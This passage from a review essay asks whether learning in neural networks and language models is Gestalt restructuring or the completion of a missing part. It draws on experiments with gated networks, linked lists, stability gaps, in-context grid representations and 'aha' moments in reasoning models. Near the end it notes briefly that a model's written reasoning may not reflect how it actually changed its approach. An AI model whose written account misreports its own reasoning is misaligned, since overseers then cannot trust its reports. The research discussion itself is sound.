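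Park and colleagues then tested what the later training added by taking the module that translates the prompt into an internal code from the final checkpoint and putting it into earlier ones. In some runs, the transplant began to produce the correct images at about the same point in training as the other interventions began to work. Apparently only the translation was missing by then, which fits completion if we count the module as one part.

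In other runs, the transplant failed, but this is weak evidence for restructuring because some of the final networks could not respond to the ordinary prompt either. A transplant cannot recover an ability that the later network never gained. Park and colleagues conclude only that the roles of the two parts might separate in some runs.

The results with exaggerated prompts could also mean that the network already had a working route from the prompt to the color, but that it was too weak for an ordinary request. Later training would then have strengthened an existing connection instead of adding one. This would not be restructuring, since no part has to change its role, but it makes whether a part was missing look more like a matter of degree.

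### Switching strategy behind a closed gate

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 people with 99 very small networks. People saw a cloud of moving dots and chose one of two responses. At first, only the direction of motion predicted the correct response, and the motion was often hard to see. Later, the color of the dots began to predict it too, though people weren't told. Color was easy to see, so anyone who noticed this could do much better on the trials where the motion was hard to see.

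Each network had one input for motion, xₘ, and one for color, x꜀. Every input passed through a weight w and a gate g:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta)$$

Here η is random noise. A penalty pushed the gates toward zero but did not affect the weights. While color was useless, its gate stayed almost closed, so its weight could grow without affecting the network's choices.

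Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if accuracy rose more steeply than it did in any member of a control group for whom color never became useful. By this measure, 49 people switched suddenly after an average delay of 130 trials, and 46 networks did so after an average of 175. Before color became useful, the color gates were near zero in all the networks, but the average size of the color weight was 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others.

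A small calculation shows why this difference matters. Color inputs had a typical size of 0.22, and the penalty had a strength of 0.07. If e is how far the network's output falls short of the correct value, the pull to open the gate exceeds the penalty when

$$0.22 \times w_c \times e > 0.07$$

The error has to exceed only 0.27 when the weight is 1.2, but 0.80 when the weight is 0.4. A larger weight therefore helps the gate start opening, and an open gate makes the weight more useful, so the change can accelerate.

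To test the role of the weights, Löwe and colleagues trained 99 new networks and set their motion and color weights, but not their gates, to the averages from the networks that had switched, just before color became useful. The share of sudden switches rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. The weights evidently helped, but the gate still had to open, so they were not the last missing part.

Löwe and colleagues' name for these hidden weights, "silent knowledge", is misleading because color was random when the weights formed, so there was no color rule to learn. The weights grew because of noise in training, and without this noise no network switched suddenly. They made the networks ready to learn from color but did not encode which color went with which response.

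The comparison with people is also weaker evidence than the similar numbers make it seem. The share of networks that switched suddenly ranged from none to all depending on the amount of noise, so the match between 46 and 49 depends on the settings. Networks with a hidden layer switched suddenly in only 18 of 99 cases. Löwe explains in her thesis, *Insight under the learning lens* (2024), that she studies insight only through abrupt changes in performance. The similar curves show that gradual training can produce human-like switches, but people may have switched for other reasons.

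Opening a closed gate is completion in the simplest case, like connecting an h₃ that was already present but had an output weight of zero. The color weight multiplied the color input both before and after the switch.

In the networks that switched suddenly, however, the average color gate ended at 0.7, while the motion gate ended at 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the other networks. Motion had lost much of its influence, so the change of strategy also involved partial replacement. Closing the color gate again would be a good test. If the network had only opened that gate, closing it should restore the old performance. With a weaker motion signal, the network would probably do worse than it did before the switch.

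## When one added fact rearranges existing knowledge

The missing part can be a fact instead of a unit, a head or an open gate. Sometimes one new fact changes how everything the network learned before fits together. This is the hardest case to classify. It looks like completion because only one thing was missing, but also like restructuring because so many existing relations change.

### Two lists and one unknown

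Suppose a network stores items as positions on a line and has learned two short lists. Items A1, A2 and A3 sit at 0, 1 and 2. Items B1, B2 and B3 sit at b, b + 1 and b + 2, but none of the facts it has learned determines b. The network then learns that B1 lies one step after A3. This sets b = 3 and settles all nine comparisons between the lists, because each of them depends on the same unknown:

$$B_j - A_i = b + j - i$$

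If the network happened to start with b = 0, the distances from the A items to the B items change as follows:

| | From A1 | From A2 | From A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B1 | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 | −2 → 1 |
| To B2 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 |
| To B3 | 2 → 5 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 3 |

The six distances within the lists stay the same.

The result of a transplant depends on how the network stores the positions. If it stores each one separately, copying only B1's new position into the old network corrects three of the nine distances, for a recovery score of one third, but makes the distances from B1 to B2 and B3 wrong. Correcting all the distances requires copying all three B positions. If the network stores one starting point for the whole list, as in the model by Yang and Maass, copying that single number recovers the whole gain.

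### Facts as equations

Rydel turned this kind of example into a general theory. The networks in it learn a position for every item and a displacement for every relation, such as "one step after". A fact that relation r leads from item a to item b has the error

$$\epsilon = x_a + r - x_b$$

and training reduces the squares of these errors. Because facts of this kind fix only differences, a few items also have anchors, which pull them toward set positions.

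In the small example, the network has to learn six positions and the step length r, which makes seven numbers. If anchors hold A1 at 0 and A2 at 1, there are six equations before the link is added. Each row of the table lists the coefficients of one equation, and the last column shows how much the row's total changes when B1, B2 and B3 all increase by 1.

| Equation | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | r | Effect of moving list B |
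|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 + r = A2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 + r = A3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 + r = B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 + r = B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Link: A3 + r = B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The changes that leave every equation satisfied form the null space. Before the link is added, the only such change is moving list B as a whole. The link rules out that move because the link's last entry isn't zero. But the fact that B3 lies two steps after B1 would leave b undetermined, however often the network practiced it, because that fact stays true when the whole list moves.

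The same idea gives a test of whether the evidence determines the answer to a question. Write the question as a row of coefficients ℓ, and let P be the projection onto the directions that the equations constrain. If at least one solution gives the intended answer, the evidence determines that answer exactly when Pℓ = ℓ. Rydel measures the remaining ambiguity by

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \ell - P\ell \rVert}{\lVert \ell \rVert}$$

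For the question of whether B1 lies one step after A3, ℓ is the last row of the table and has length √3. Its component along the free direction has length 1/√3, so ρ is 1/3 before the link and 0 afterward.

The test applies to the facts themselves and does not show how long training will take. In the simplest networks, the error along each direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time, τ sets the overall speed and λ measures how strongly the facts constrain that direction. A free direction has λ = 0 and never changes, but a weakly constrained one can take very long to learn, so a late gain is not evidence that a fact was missing. In one experiment, the facts determined all 16 of the laws a network had to learn, yet the typical time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to about 21,400 passes through the data.

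### Joining two structures

Rydel tested the theory on networks of three depths. At depth 1, the network is a table of positions and displacements, each with 16 numbers. At depths 2 and 3, it computes the same table as a product of two or three matrices, which changes how the network trains but not what it can represent. Each experiment used 200 randomly generated worlds per depth.

In the experiment closest to the example above, the world had two three-by-three grids of items, and anchors fixed only the first grid in place. After long training on facts within each grid, Rydel added one fact that connected the grids through a relation the network had already learned. The test used the other 80 pairs of items from different grids. Each question gave a starting item and the number of steps to take in each direction, and the network's answer was the item, out of all 18, nearest to the resulting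 position.

Before the link was added, the networks answered on average 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4 of the 80 questions correctly at the three depths. These averages include a few lucky worlds with higher scores, one of which had 63 correct answers.

The other linking experiment concerned an ambiguous law. In these worlds, relation z is supposed to have the same effect as x followed by y. The training data included 16 chains of x and y, but z appeared only between four pairs of unrelated items. The network could fit these facts with any displacement for z, as long as the far ends of the four pairs moved with it. The free direction therefore involves five quantities (z and four items), so ρ is 1/√15, or about 0.26. Adding one z fact between the ends of a chain reduced ρ to essentially zero.

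The table gives results for the grids 30,000 passes after the link was added and for the law 2,000 passes after it was added. Networks without the link started from the same weights and continued training on the old facts. Success means 72 correct answers for the grids and 90% accuracy for the law.

| Experiment | Depth | Correct with link | Correct without link | Median passes to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
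| Joining two grids | 1 | 77.8 of 80 | 0.7 of 80 | 24,082 |
| Joining two grids | 2 | 79.9 of 80 | 0.0 of 80 | 3,771 |
| Joining two grids | 3 | 80.0 of 80 | 0.0 of 80 | 2,250 |
| Ambiguous law | 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% | 1,850 |
| Ambiguous law | 2 | 100.0% | 3.2% | 160 |
| Ambiguous law | 3 | 100.0% | 2.6% | 60 |

The controls are convincing because extra training on the old facts achieved almost nothing. The theory also predicted when each network would succeed from its initial weights, without being fitted to the network's later performance. For the grids, at least 95% of these predictions were as accurate as the spacing between checks allowed.

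The linking fact settles all the comparisons at once, but the networks took many training passes to learn the consequences. Every pass included the linking fact and all the old facts. The old facts matter because training on the linking fact directly changes only the items and relation it mentions, and training on the old facts then adjusts the remaining items to fit.

### Whether forgetting is a sign of restructuring

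After the grids were linked, the network got at least one of 24 old facts wrong at some point in 468 of the 600 worlds, and in 467 of these it later recovered them all. This never happened without the link. The network typically lost one or two facts in an affected world, and average accuracy on the old facts never fell below 93%.

This can happen in the small example, where the link is off by 3 when b = 0. Suppose one large training step moves B1 up to 0.75 and A3 down to 1.25, while r stays at 1. Adding r to B1 now gives 1.75, which is closer to B3 at 2 than to B2 at 1, so the network gives the wrong answer to a question about list B that it could answer before. Training on the old facts then moves B2 and B3 up as well, which restores the correct answer.

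It is tempting to treat such a loss as a sign that the network is restructuring what it knows. But the new arrangement does not require any forgetting. If the positions before and after the link, E₀ and E₁, both satisfy the old equations AE = C, so does every mixture of them:

$$A\bigl((1-s)E_0 + sE_1\bigr) = (1-s)C + sC = C$$

List B could therefore slide from 0 to 3 without disturbing a single old fact. The loss comes from the route that training takes.

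Some rearrangements avoid the loss. Rydel detected none in 132 of the 600 worlds. For the ambiguous law, Rydel repeated the runs for 30 worlds at each depth, and all 72 old facts stayed correct at every check. The eightfold faster shared input in Yang and Maass's model suggests another way to avoid the loss. If a similar rule closed the gap of 3 in one step and moved both lists equally, B1 would rise by 1.5 and the rest of list B by 1.33. The distance from B1 to B2 would shrink only from 1 to 0.83, too little to cause a mistake.

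The same loss can happen without restructuring. Suppose the new fact links B1 to a new item C, which starts at 2, instead of to A3. The same training step would again move B1 to 0.75 and cause the same mistake, although the network could fit the new fact by moving C to −1 and leaving list B where it was. Rydel's controls received no new fact, so we can't tell from them whether the losses came from the rearrangement or would have followed any new fact that fitted badly at first. Attaching a new item to one of the grids would be a useful comparison.

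Researchers have found similar losses in many networks that learn one task after another. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) named this the stability gap, a drop in performance on old tasks at the start of a new one, followed by recovery. Earlier work had mostly missed it by testing networks only at the end of each task. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the gap remains even if the network keeps training on all the old data.

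It also appears when the new material is the same kind as the old. *Chunking* (2023) found it when each new portion of data came from the same distribution as the old, and *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar result for networks that kept all the old data. There is no obvious reason for more examples of the same kind to require a new arrangement. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training methods with momentum, which overshoot when the task changes. It also cites evidence that much of the gap arises in the final classification layer, so the loss may be a poor guide to what happens in the rest of the network.

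*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives some support to the opposite view. It suggests that an abrupt switch to new examples can force a network to reorganize its representations rapidly, which damages its performance on old tasks. Phasing them in gradually made the gap smaller, as expected under this explanation. But gradual training should also reduce overshooting, so the result fits both explanations.

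A more direct test is to mix the weights from before and after the change and see whether the old ability survives along the straight line between them. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on networks that learned to balance a pole through trial and error. The three tasks differed only in how the networks received their observations, and the networks kept practicing every task they had seen. All four training methods produced a sharp temporary drop in performance. With two of them, performance on the first task stayed close to its usual level along the straight line, so the drop came from the path that training took. With the other two, performance also fell along the line. This would be consistent with a real conflict between the old and new arrangements, but in a nonlinear network a curved path might still avoid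 the drop.

Where the errors occur may be more informative than whether they occur. In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay studied networks that change some of their own connections while learning. After the networks practiced separately on lists A to D and E to H, four trials with the linking pair D and E were enough to join the lists. The networks then did poorly on the old pairs beside the link, especially C and D, as monkeys do in similar experiments. The small example would lead us to expect errors on these pairs. Miconi and Kay tested only one trial after the link, so their results do not show whether performance on these pairs recovered.

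### Complete evidence and an unchanged arrangement

In the grid experiment, completing the evidence and restructuring the representation were the same event described at two levels. The evidence lacked one equation, and supplying it changed the arrangement of the 81 pairs of items from different grids while preserving that of the 72 pairs from the same grid. Both descriptions are needed, since completion explains why one fact was enough and restructuring describes what happened to the stored positions.

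Learning a new fact does not always rearrange existing knowledge. Some of Miconi and Kay's networks could learn an order but could not join two lists, even though the linking pair gave them all the information they needed. These networks changed only the representations of items in the current trial. In the successful networks, a trial with D and E also changed the representations of their neighbors, C and F. Similarly, about half of the people in the brispiness experiment learned the link but treated it as an exception.

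A representation may also change while the evidence stays the same. The lucky world, which had 63 correct answers before the link was added, was at depth 3. When training continued on the same facts without the link, its score fell to zero. This may have happened because a deeper network can move along free directions while it is still correcting other errors, although small changes in the learned steps could also have contributed.

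Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, examine a fact that cannot fit the existing order. Their learner knows that item 1 outranks item 2, item 2 outranks item 3, and so on to item 9, but it also has to learn that item 6 outranks item 4. The learner has fixed features and a trained readout. For pairs it has not seen, it compares the items' learned ranks. For a training pair with correct answer y, its output is

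$$f = m\,y + (1-m)(r_j - r_k)$$

where r_j and r_k are the two ranks and m is the weight of a memorized answer for that particular pair. The learner can therefore store the exception as an addition, but the exception still affects the ranks. Items 1 to 3 move down and items 7 to 9 move up, sometimes so far that item 7 outranks item 3, although the exception mentions neither.

Cheng and Lippl found the same error in language models when they trained only the readout and strongly penalized changes to it. One added fact can thus produce both a memorized exception and a new ranking without any change in the encoder, and the new ranking can be worse than the old one.

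Rydel's worlds exclude such conflicts. Every relation is a fixed displacement, the new fact is always consistent with the old ones, and the questions about the grids give the number of steps, so the network does not have to find the route. The networks are also linear, so it is still unclear whether the theory can predict when a nonlinear network will rearrange its knowledge instead of storing an exception. Each linking experiment also left only one direction free, which the link then fixed. With a third list, the small example would have two unknowns and 27 comparisons between lists, and the link from A3 to B1 would settle only nine of those comparisons.

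## Whether the Gestalt distinction holds for networks

When one fact joins two lists, many old relations change together, much as Wertheimer described a solver who comes to see how everything in a problem fits together. But the Gestalt idea of restructuring combines four claims, and a network can satisfy some of them without the others:

- A part's role depends on the whole it belongs to.
- An earlier, unsuitable organization blocks the solution.
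- The change is sudden.
- The change happens while someone is thinking about one problem.

Each Gestalt claim has a counterpart that researchers can measure in a network. The claim about roles holds in a moderate form, which is enough to distinguish restructuring from completion. The claim about blocking also holds, although a block can come before either kind of change. Suddenness does not work as part of the definition. The claim about a single problem needs restating, because a network changes its weights during training but only its activations while it reads a prompt.

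### Roles that depend on the whole

In 1890, the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels observed that a tune is still the same tune when played in another key, although every note is different. A close counterpart in networks is rotation, which can change every activation in a layer without changing the distances between activation vectors or the network's output.

Conversely, the same part can improve one network and worsen another. In the exclusive-or example, a network with only u₂ answers 0, 0, 1, 0, which is right on three of the four inputs. Adding u₁ makes all four answers right, but adding u₁ to the old network of h₁ and h₂ cuts the right answers from three to two. A researcher can therefore measure how much a part's role depends on the whole by adding it to different networks and comparing how their performance changes.

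Wertheimer made the stronger claim that the whole comes first and defines its parts, so that people hear a melody before they pick out its notes. This does not hold for networks in general. The unit h₁ computes relu(x₁) whatever the other units do, and h₃ works as soon as it is moved into a network that never had it. A part can compute the same function of its inputs regardless of the other parts, but its contribution to the answer depends on them. Restructuring requires only this dependence of contributions on other parts. In Singh and colleagues' transformer, for example, the layer 2 heads served a new strategy because the layer 1 heads had changed roles.

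### Three arguments against the distinction

A skeptic could accept all this and still deny that restructuring and completion are different kinds of change.

#### Every change is an addition

1. A training step turns the weights w into w + Δw.
2. The later network is therefore always the earlier one with something added.
3. Completion means adding something to the earlier network.
4. So all learning is completion.

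The third premise leaves out half of the definition of completion, which also requires the existing parts to keep doing what they did. An addition can stop them from doing so. For example, adding −1 to a weight of 1 makes it zero, which removes the connection.

A more careful skeptic could look at what the units compute instead of at the weights. On the four exclusive-or inputs,

$$u_1 = h_1 - h_3, \qquad u_2 = h_2 - h_3, \qquad u_1 + u_2 = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$$

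Although the last expression is the completed network, the restructured network does not consist of the old units plus the missing one. Its hidden layer has the same activations for 00 and 11, while h₁ has different values for them, so the restructured network no longer computes h₁ anywhere. The equations only compare values on the four binary inputs, which is not enough to establish that a network still computes h₁. They also fail on other inputs. When both inputs are ½, u₁ is 0 but h₁ − h₃ is ½. A network preserves an old function only if it still computes that function somewhere, and researchers can check whether it does.

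#### The verdict depends on the choice of parts

1. Changing h₁ and h₂ into u₁ and u₂ is restructuring if units are the parts and completion if connections are.
2. Nothing in the network makes one of these divisions the right one.
3. If a verdict depends on a choice that the facts do not settle, it is not a fact about the network.
4. So there is no fact about whether the network restructured.

The third premise is false here. A passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground, and both statements are true. Similarly, the units changed roles, and that is true no matter who asks. The Gestalt psychologists' own examples also depend on a choice of parts. If the parts of VI = VI + VI are its thirteen sticks, the solution turns one stick and leaves the other twelve alone. If the parts are its symbols, the solution replaces the plus sign with an equals sign.

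This reply implies that the statement "the network restructured" is incomplete until a researcher says what the parts are, and that two researchers who divide the network into different parts may not really disagree. The second premise is also somewhat too strong, because some divisions are more useful than others, as units were more useful than connections in this example.

#### The difference is only one of degree

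1. A continuous series of cases leads from pure completion to pure restructuring.
2. No point in the series is a natural boundary.
3. A distinction without a natural boundary is not real.
4. So the distinction between restructuring and completion is not real.

The first two premises are right, and the exclusive-or networks can show why. Let s be any number from 0 to 1, and let the output be

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - s\,x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - s\,x_1) - 2(1-s)\,h_3$$

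Every value of s gives the right answer on all four inputs. With s = 0, the network is the old one plus h₃. With s = 1, h₃ has no effect and the old units have become u₁ and u₂.

The third premise fails because a difference of degree can still be measured, as the difference between hot and cold can. For input 11, the old network's output was 2, but the correct output is 0. The changed units lower the output by 2s and the new unit lowers it by 2(1 − s), so at s = 0.3, restructuring accounts for 30% of the correction and completion for 70%.

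The division is this clean only because the contributions are additive. Suppose s = 0.5 and a researcher counts right answers instead. Removing h₃ changes the answer on input 11 to 1, and so does restoring h₁ and h₂ to their old form while keeping h₃. Either intervention eliminates the whole gain, so each change seems responsible for all of it. In a large network, where many parts interact, a researcher would also have to specify how to divide the credit.

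### Choosing the shorter description

If a change fits two descriptions, one way to choose is to prefer the shorter. This is the idea behind minimum description length, a rule that counts both the length of a description and the errors it leaves unexplained. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, uses it to decide when a learner should add a new dimension to its concepts. The learner represents experiences as points u, and its current concepts span a space S. In the simplest version, the total cost is

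$$L(S) = \sum_{u} \lVert u - \Pi_S u \rVert^2 + \lambda \dim(S)$$

where Π_S u is the closest that the current concepts come to u, and λ is the price of each dimension. For example, suppose the concepts cover only the horizontal axis and the experiences are (3, 4) and (1, 2). The unexplained parts are 4 and 2, which cost 16 + 4 = 20. A vertical dimension removes this cost, so it is worth adding if λ is below 20. A dimension at right angles to everything left unexplained is never worth adding.

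This only partly supports the use of description length. The theory includes no experiments on networks, and it covers only changes that add dimensions while keeping the old ones. It therefore gives a condition under which completion is worthwhile, but doesn't compare completion with restructuring.

One could make that comparison by measuring how long a description of the later network must be for someone who already knows the earlier one. Suppose a linking fact moves all hundred items in list B up by 3. Describing the change item by item takes a hundred numbers, but "add 3 to everything in list B" takes one number and the name of the list. The shorter description shows the sense in which one fact rearranged the whole list.

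However, the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has names for items but not for lists, the short description first has to define list B. Description length can therefore help only after a researcher has chosen the parts. It can also hide a difference in mechanism. In both models of the twelve "brispy" objects, the shortest description of the new geometry is that the second set moved up by 6, but training changed different weights in each model. To distinguish the models, a researcher has to describe the changes in the weights as well as the positions.

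### An earlier organization that blocks the solution

If an unsuitable organization can block a solution in a network, earlier learning should make some later solutions harder to find. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested this by having people and networks classify eight bugs as good or bad. The bugs varied in three features, one of which gave the right answer for six bugs but not for the other two. Each network had 32 hidden units and received the same 240 trials as one of the 207 participants.

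When rule-following bugs and exceptions appeared in mixed order, the networks first learned the one-feature rule and applied it to the exceptions. Their accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance and stayed there until about trial 139. In the final test, 40% of these networks and 30% of the people still followed the rule alone. When the exceptions came in gradually after the rule, 19% of the networks and 22% of the people did.

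Rubruck and colleagues explain the difficulty by compression, in which a network stops representing features that seem irrelevant. Such features are hard to recover because the network learns slowly from them, even after they become useful. If a feature reaches the output through two weights, w and v, the correction to w is proportional to v and the correction to v is proportional to w. When both weights are 0.01, each correction is a hundred times smaller than if both were 1.

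To test this explanation, they trained new networks on a different task first. Some learned a rule with one relevant feature, and others learned exclusive-or, which needs two. The researchers measured compression with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where λᵢ is how much the hidden responses vary along direction i. The ratio is 1 if they vary along a single line and 3 if they vary equally along three directions. It was 1.09 after the simple rule and 2.93 after exclusive-or.

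The networks then learned the task with exceptions. When the examples came in mixed order, the networks that had started with the simple rule ended with 70.8% accuracy on the exceptions, compared with 73.8% for the others. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped the first group by 5.1 percentage points and the second by 1.8. When the researchers froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that only the readout learned, the gradual order helped both groups by about 11 points. The difference between the groups therefore depended on how the first task had changed the hidden layer.

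An experiment with 1,027 people showed a similar pattern. With the mixed order, 42% of those who had first learned the simple rule and 51% of those who had first learned exclusive-or reached the full solution by the last block. With the gradual order, the figures were 79% and 73%, respectively.

This is good evidence that an earlier organization can hinder learning, but the effect in the networks was small. Every group in the second experiment also had a first task, so exclusive-or may have helped as much as the simple rule hindered. A network that still followed the rule after 240 trials might have learned the exceptions with more training.

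Even a clear block would not show that the solution requires restructuring. The gradual order moved the two exceptions farther apart along a new direction than the other order did, but their separation along the rule's direction was about the same in both. That looks more like completion, in which the network gained a missing part that its old organization had delayed. It looks this way partly because the researchers defined the new direction to be at right angles to the rule's.

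### Speed is a separate property

Suddenness is easy to measure, for example as the share of the total change that falls within the fastest tenth of a training run. A steady change gives 10%, and a single jump gives 100%. But this share does not depend on whether the change is restructuring or completion. A closed gate can open quickly and supply only a missing part, while the heads in Singh and colleagues' transformer took on new roles gradually. For networks, as for people, suddenness should therefore not be part of the definition of restructuring.

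### Reorganization within one prompt

Training a network takes many steps, while a person can restructure their view of a matchstick equation within minutes. A language model that adapts to its prompt without changing its weights is a closer parallel to human restructuring.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 familiar but unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a walk that moved from each word to a random neighbor. The model had to predict a word that could come next, without ever seeing the grid.

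The researchers averaged the model's internal responses to each word over its recent appearances and computed an energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where hᵢ is the average response to word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbors on the grid and 0 for other pairs. The energy is low when neighbors have similar responses. It would also be 0 if the model responded to every word in the same way, but plots showed that the words stayed distinct.

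As the prompt grew longer, a two-dimensional plot of the responses came to resemble the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. In another experiment, the words formed a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's responses to these two words were still close together in layer 6 but nearly opposite by layer 26, so the prompt had overridden their usual similarity.

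Park and colleagues also did a preliminary test of whether the model uses this arrangement. They moved its response to the last word to another word's position along the two main directions. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbor of that other word in 57% of cases, up from 17% without the change.

The result was different for words that already had a strong order. Llama represents the days of the week as a ring. When the days were placed in shuffled order on a new ring, the old ring stayed in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the new order, so an existing organization evidently need not block a new one. By geometry alone, this looks like completion, whereas the change with unrelated words looks like restructuring.

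The parallel with human insight is also limited because the prompts supplied up to about 1,400 words of new evidence, while a person stuck on a matchstick equation receives none. In this respect, the model's task is more like learning from examples than solving a puzzle.

### New geometry from old heads

The new arrangement may also be a side effect. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) points out that a model can solve the grid task by copying. Induction heads can do this because whatever followed a word earlier in the walk is a valid prediction when the word appears again. They rely on previous-token heads, which bring in information about the preceding word.

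Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid visible in the responses. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30% and destroyed the grid. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%.

Previous-token heads could produce the geometry by mixing each word's response with those of its neighbors, because the preceding word in a walk is always a neighbor. Arditi showed that one round of such mixing turns random responses into a recognizable grid. For example, suppose the words form a large ring and their responses start with length 1 and at right angles to one another, so that every squared distance is 2. After adding the average of its two neighbors' responses to each response, the squared distance is 1 between neighbors, 2.5 between words two steps apart, and 3 between all other pairs.

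On this account, the heads do what they always did, and only the words they process are new. The words have a new arrangement, but no part of the network has a new role, so if heads are the parts, there has been neither restructuring nor completion. However, the account does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the prompt when previous-token heads work from the start, as Arditi acknowledges.

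Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found evidence for an intermediate position. Removing the three directions that carried most of the grid reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing 32 of the copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, near chance (19%). The geometry seems to contribute to the predictions, but the model can do much of the task without it.

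Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying and a representation of the whole graph work together. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring in one prompt and found both shapes in the model's responses, in separate directions. They then took the model's late-layer response to the last word of a grid prompt and put it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. This moved the predictions almost entirely toward the grid, including connections absent from the ring prompt. But those connections almost certainly appeared in the grid prompt, so the transferred response could contain copied information.

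The same study includes a test of description length. Listing the grid's 24 connections takes 96 bits, and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. The model seemed to adopt the grid less readily, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret as a penalty for complexity. But with only two graphs, a bias against the grid for any other reason would look the same. They would need more graphs to test whether the bias grows with description length.

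If the words had taken on new roles, the model should be able to use those roles in other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models often can't. They reproduced the reorganization in four other models, then added examples of a rule such as "go two steps down the grid" and asked the models to apply it to a new word. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid and generally did worse on the larger one. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, several exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

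Lepori and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 that can reason in writing before they answer, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Representational geometry therefore does change within one prompt, and models can partly use the change, but it does not give the parts new roles throughout the problem, as the Gestalt idea requires.

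### "Aha" phrases in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are a better parallel to someone stuck on a puzzle because they can change their approach without new evidence. When one such model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote "Wait" and reconsidered its work, its developers called this an aha moment. Such phrases alone are poor evidence of restructuring. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding that models could already produce self-reflection at the start of the training that supposedly taught it to them.

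d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined over a million written solutions to crossword clues, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles. Most came from small models at different stages of training. Another language model judged whether each solution contained a real change of strategy, and about 6% did. For the smallest model, solutions with a change were right 2.6% of the time and those without one 16.4% of the time.

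That comparison exaggerates the harm, because changes were most common on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. Among attempts at the same problem, accuracy in mathematics was about 8 percentage points lower when the model changed strategy, and in crosswords there was no reliable difference. Even in mathematics, the model may have changed strategy because the attempt was already going badly. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the model to reconsider, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%, so reconsideration can help even if spontaneous changes usually don't.

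In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They counted a reflective passage as a real revision only if the model already had an interpretation, something prompted it to change a core part of that interpretation, and it gave evidence for the change. Depending on the model, 15% to 67% of the reflective passages qualified. Models also abandoned 8% to 60% of the better interpretations they found.

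The same experiments give evidence of blocking within one problem. Guo and colleagues took cases in which a model had identified a conflict but still favored a wrong answer. They had the model continue with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Without the earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 25% of cases instead of 57%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9% instead of 48%. But the share of right answers rose only from 10% to 18% for Plus and from 11% to 16% for Max. As in Weisberg's nine-dot experiment, removing the obstacle was not enough to produce the solution.

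Factual hints helped more than interpretive ones. Telling three models what was in the picture raised their accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Adding a hint about how to interpret the picture changed accuracy by a further 5, 1 and −2 points. This suggests that the models often lacked information rather than a better way to organize what they had. However, the interpretive hint always came second, when there was less left to gain. All these measures also rely on what the models wrote, and a model can change its approach without writing that it has, or write "wait" and continue as before.
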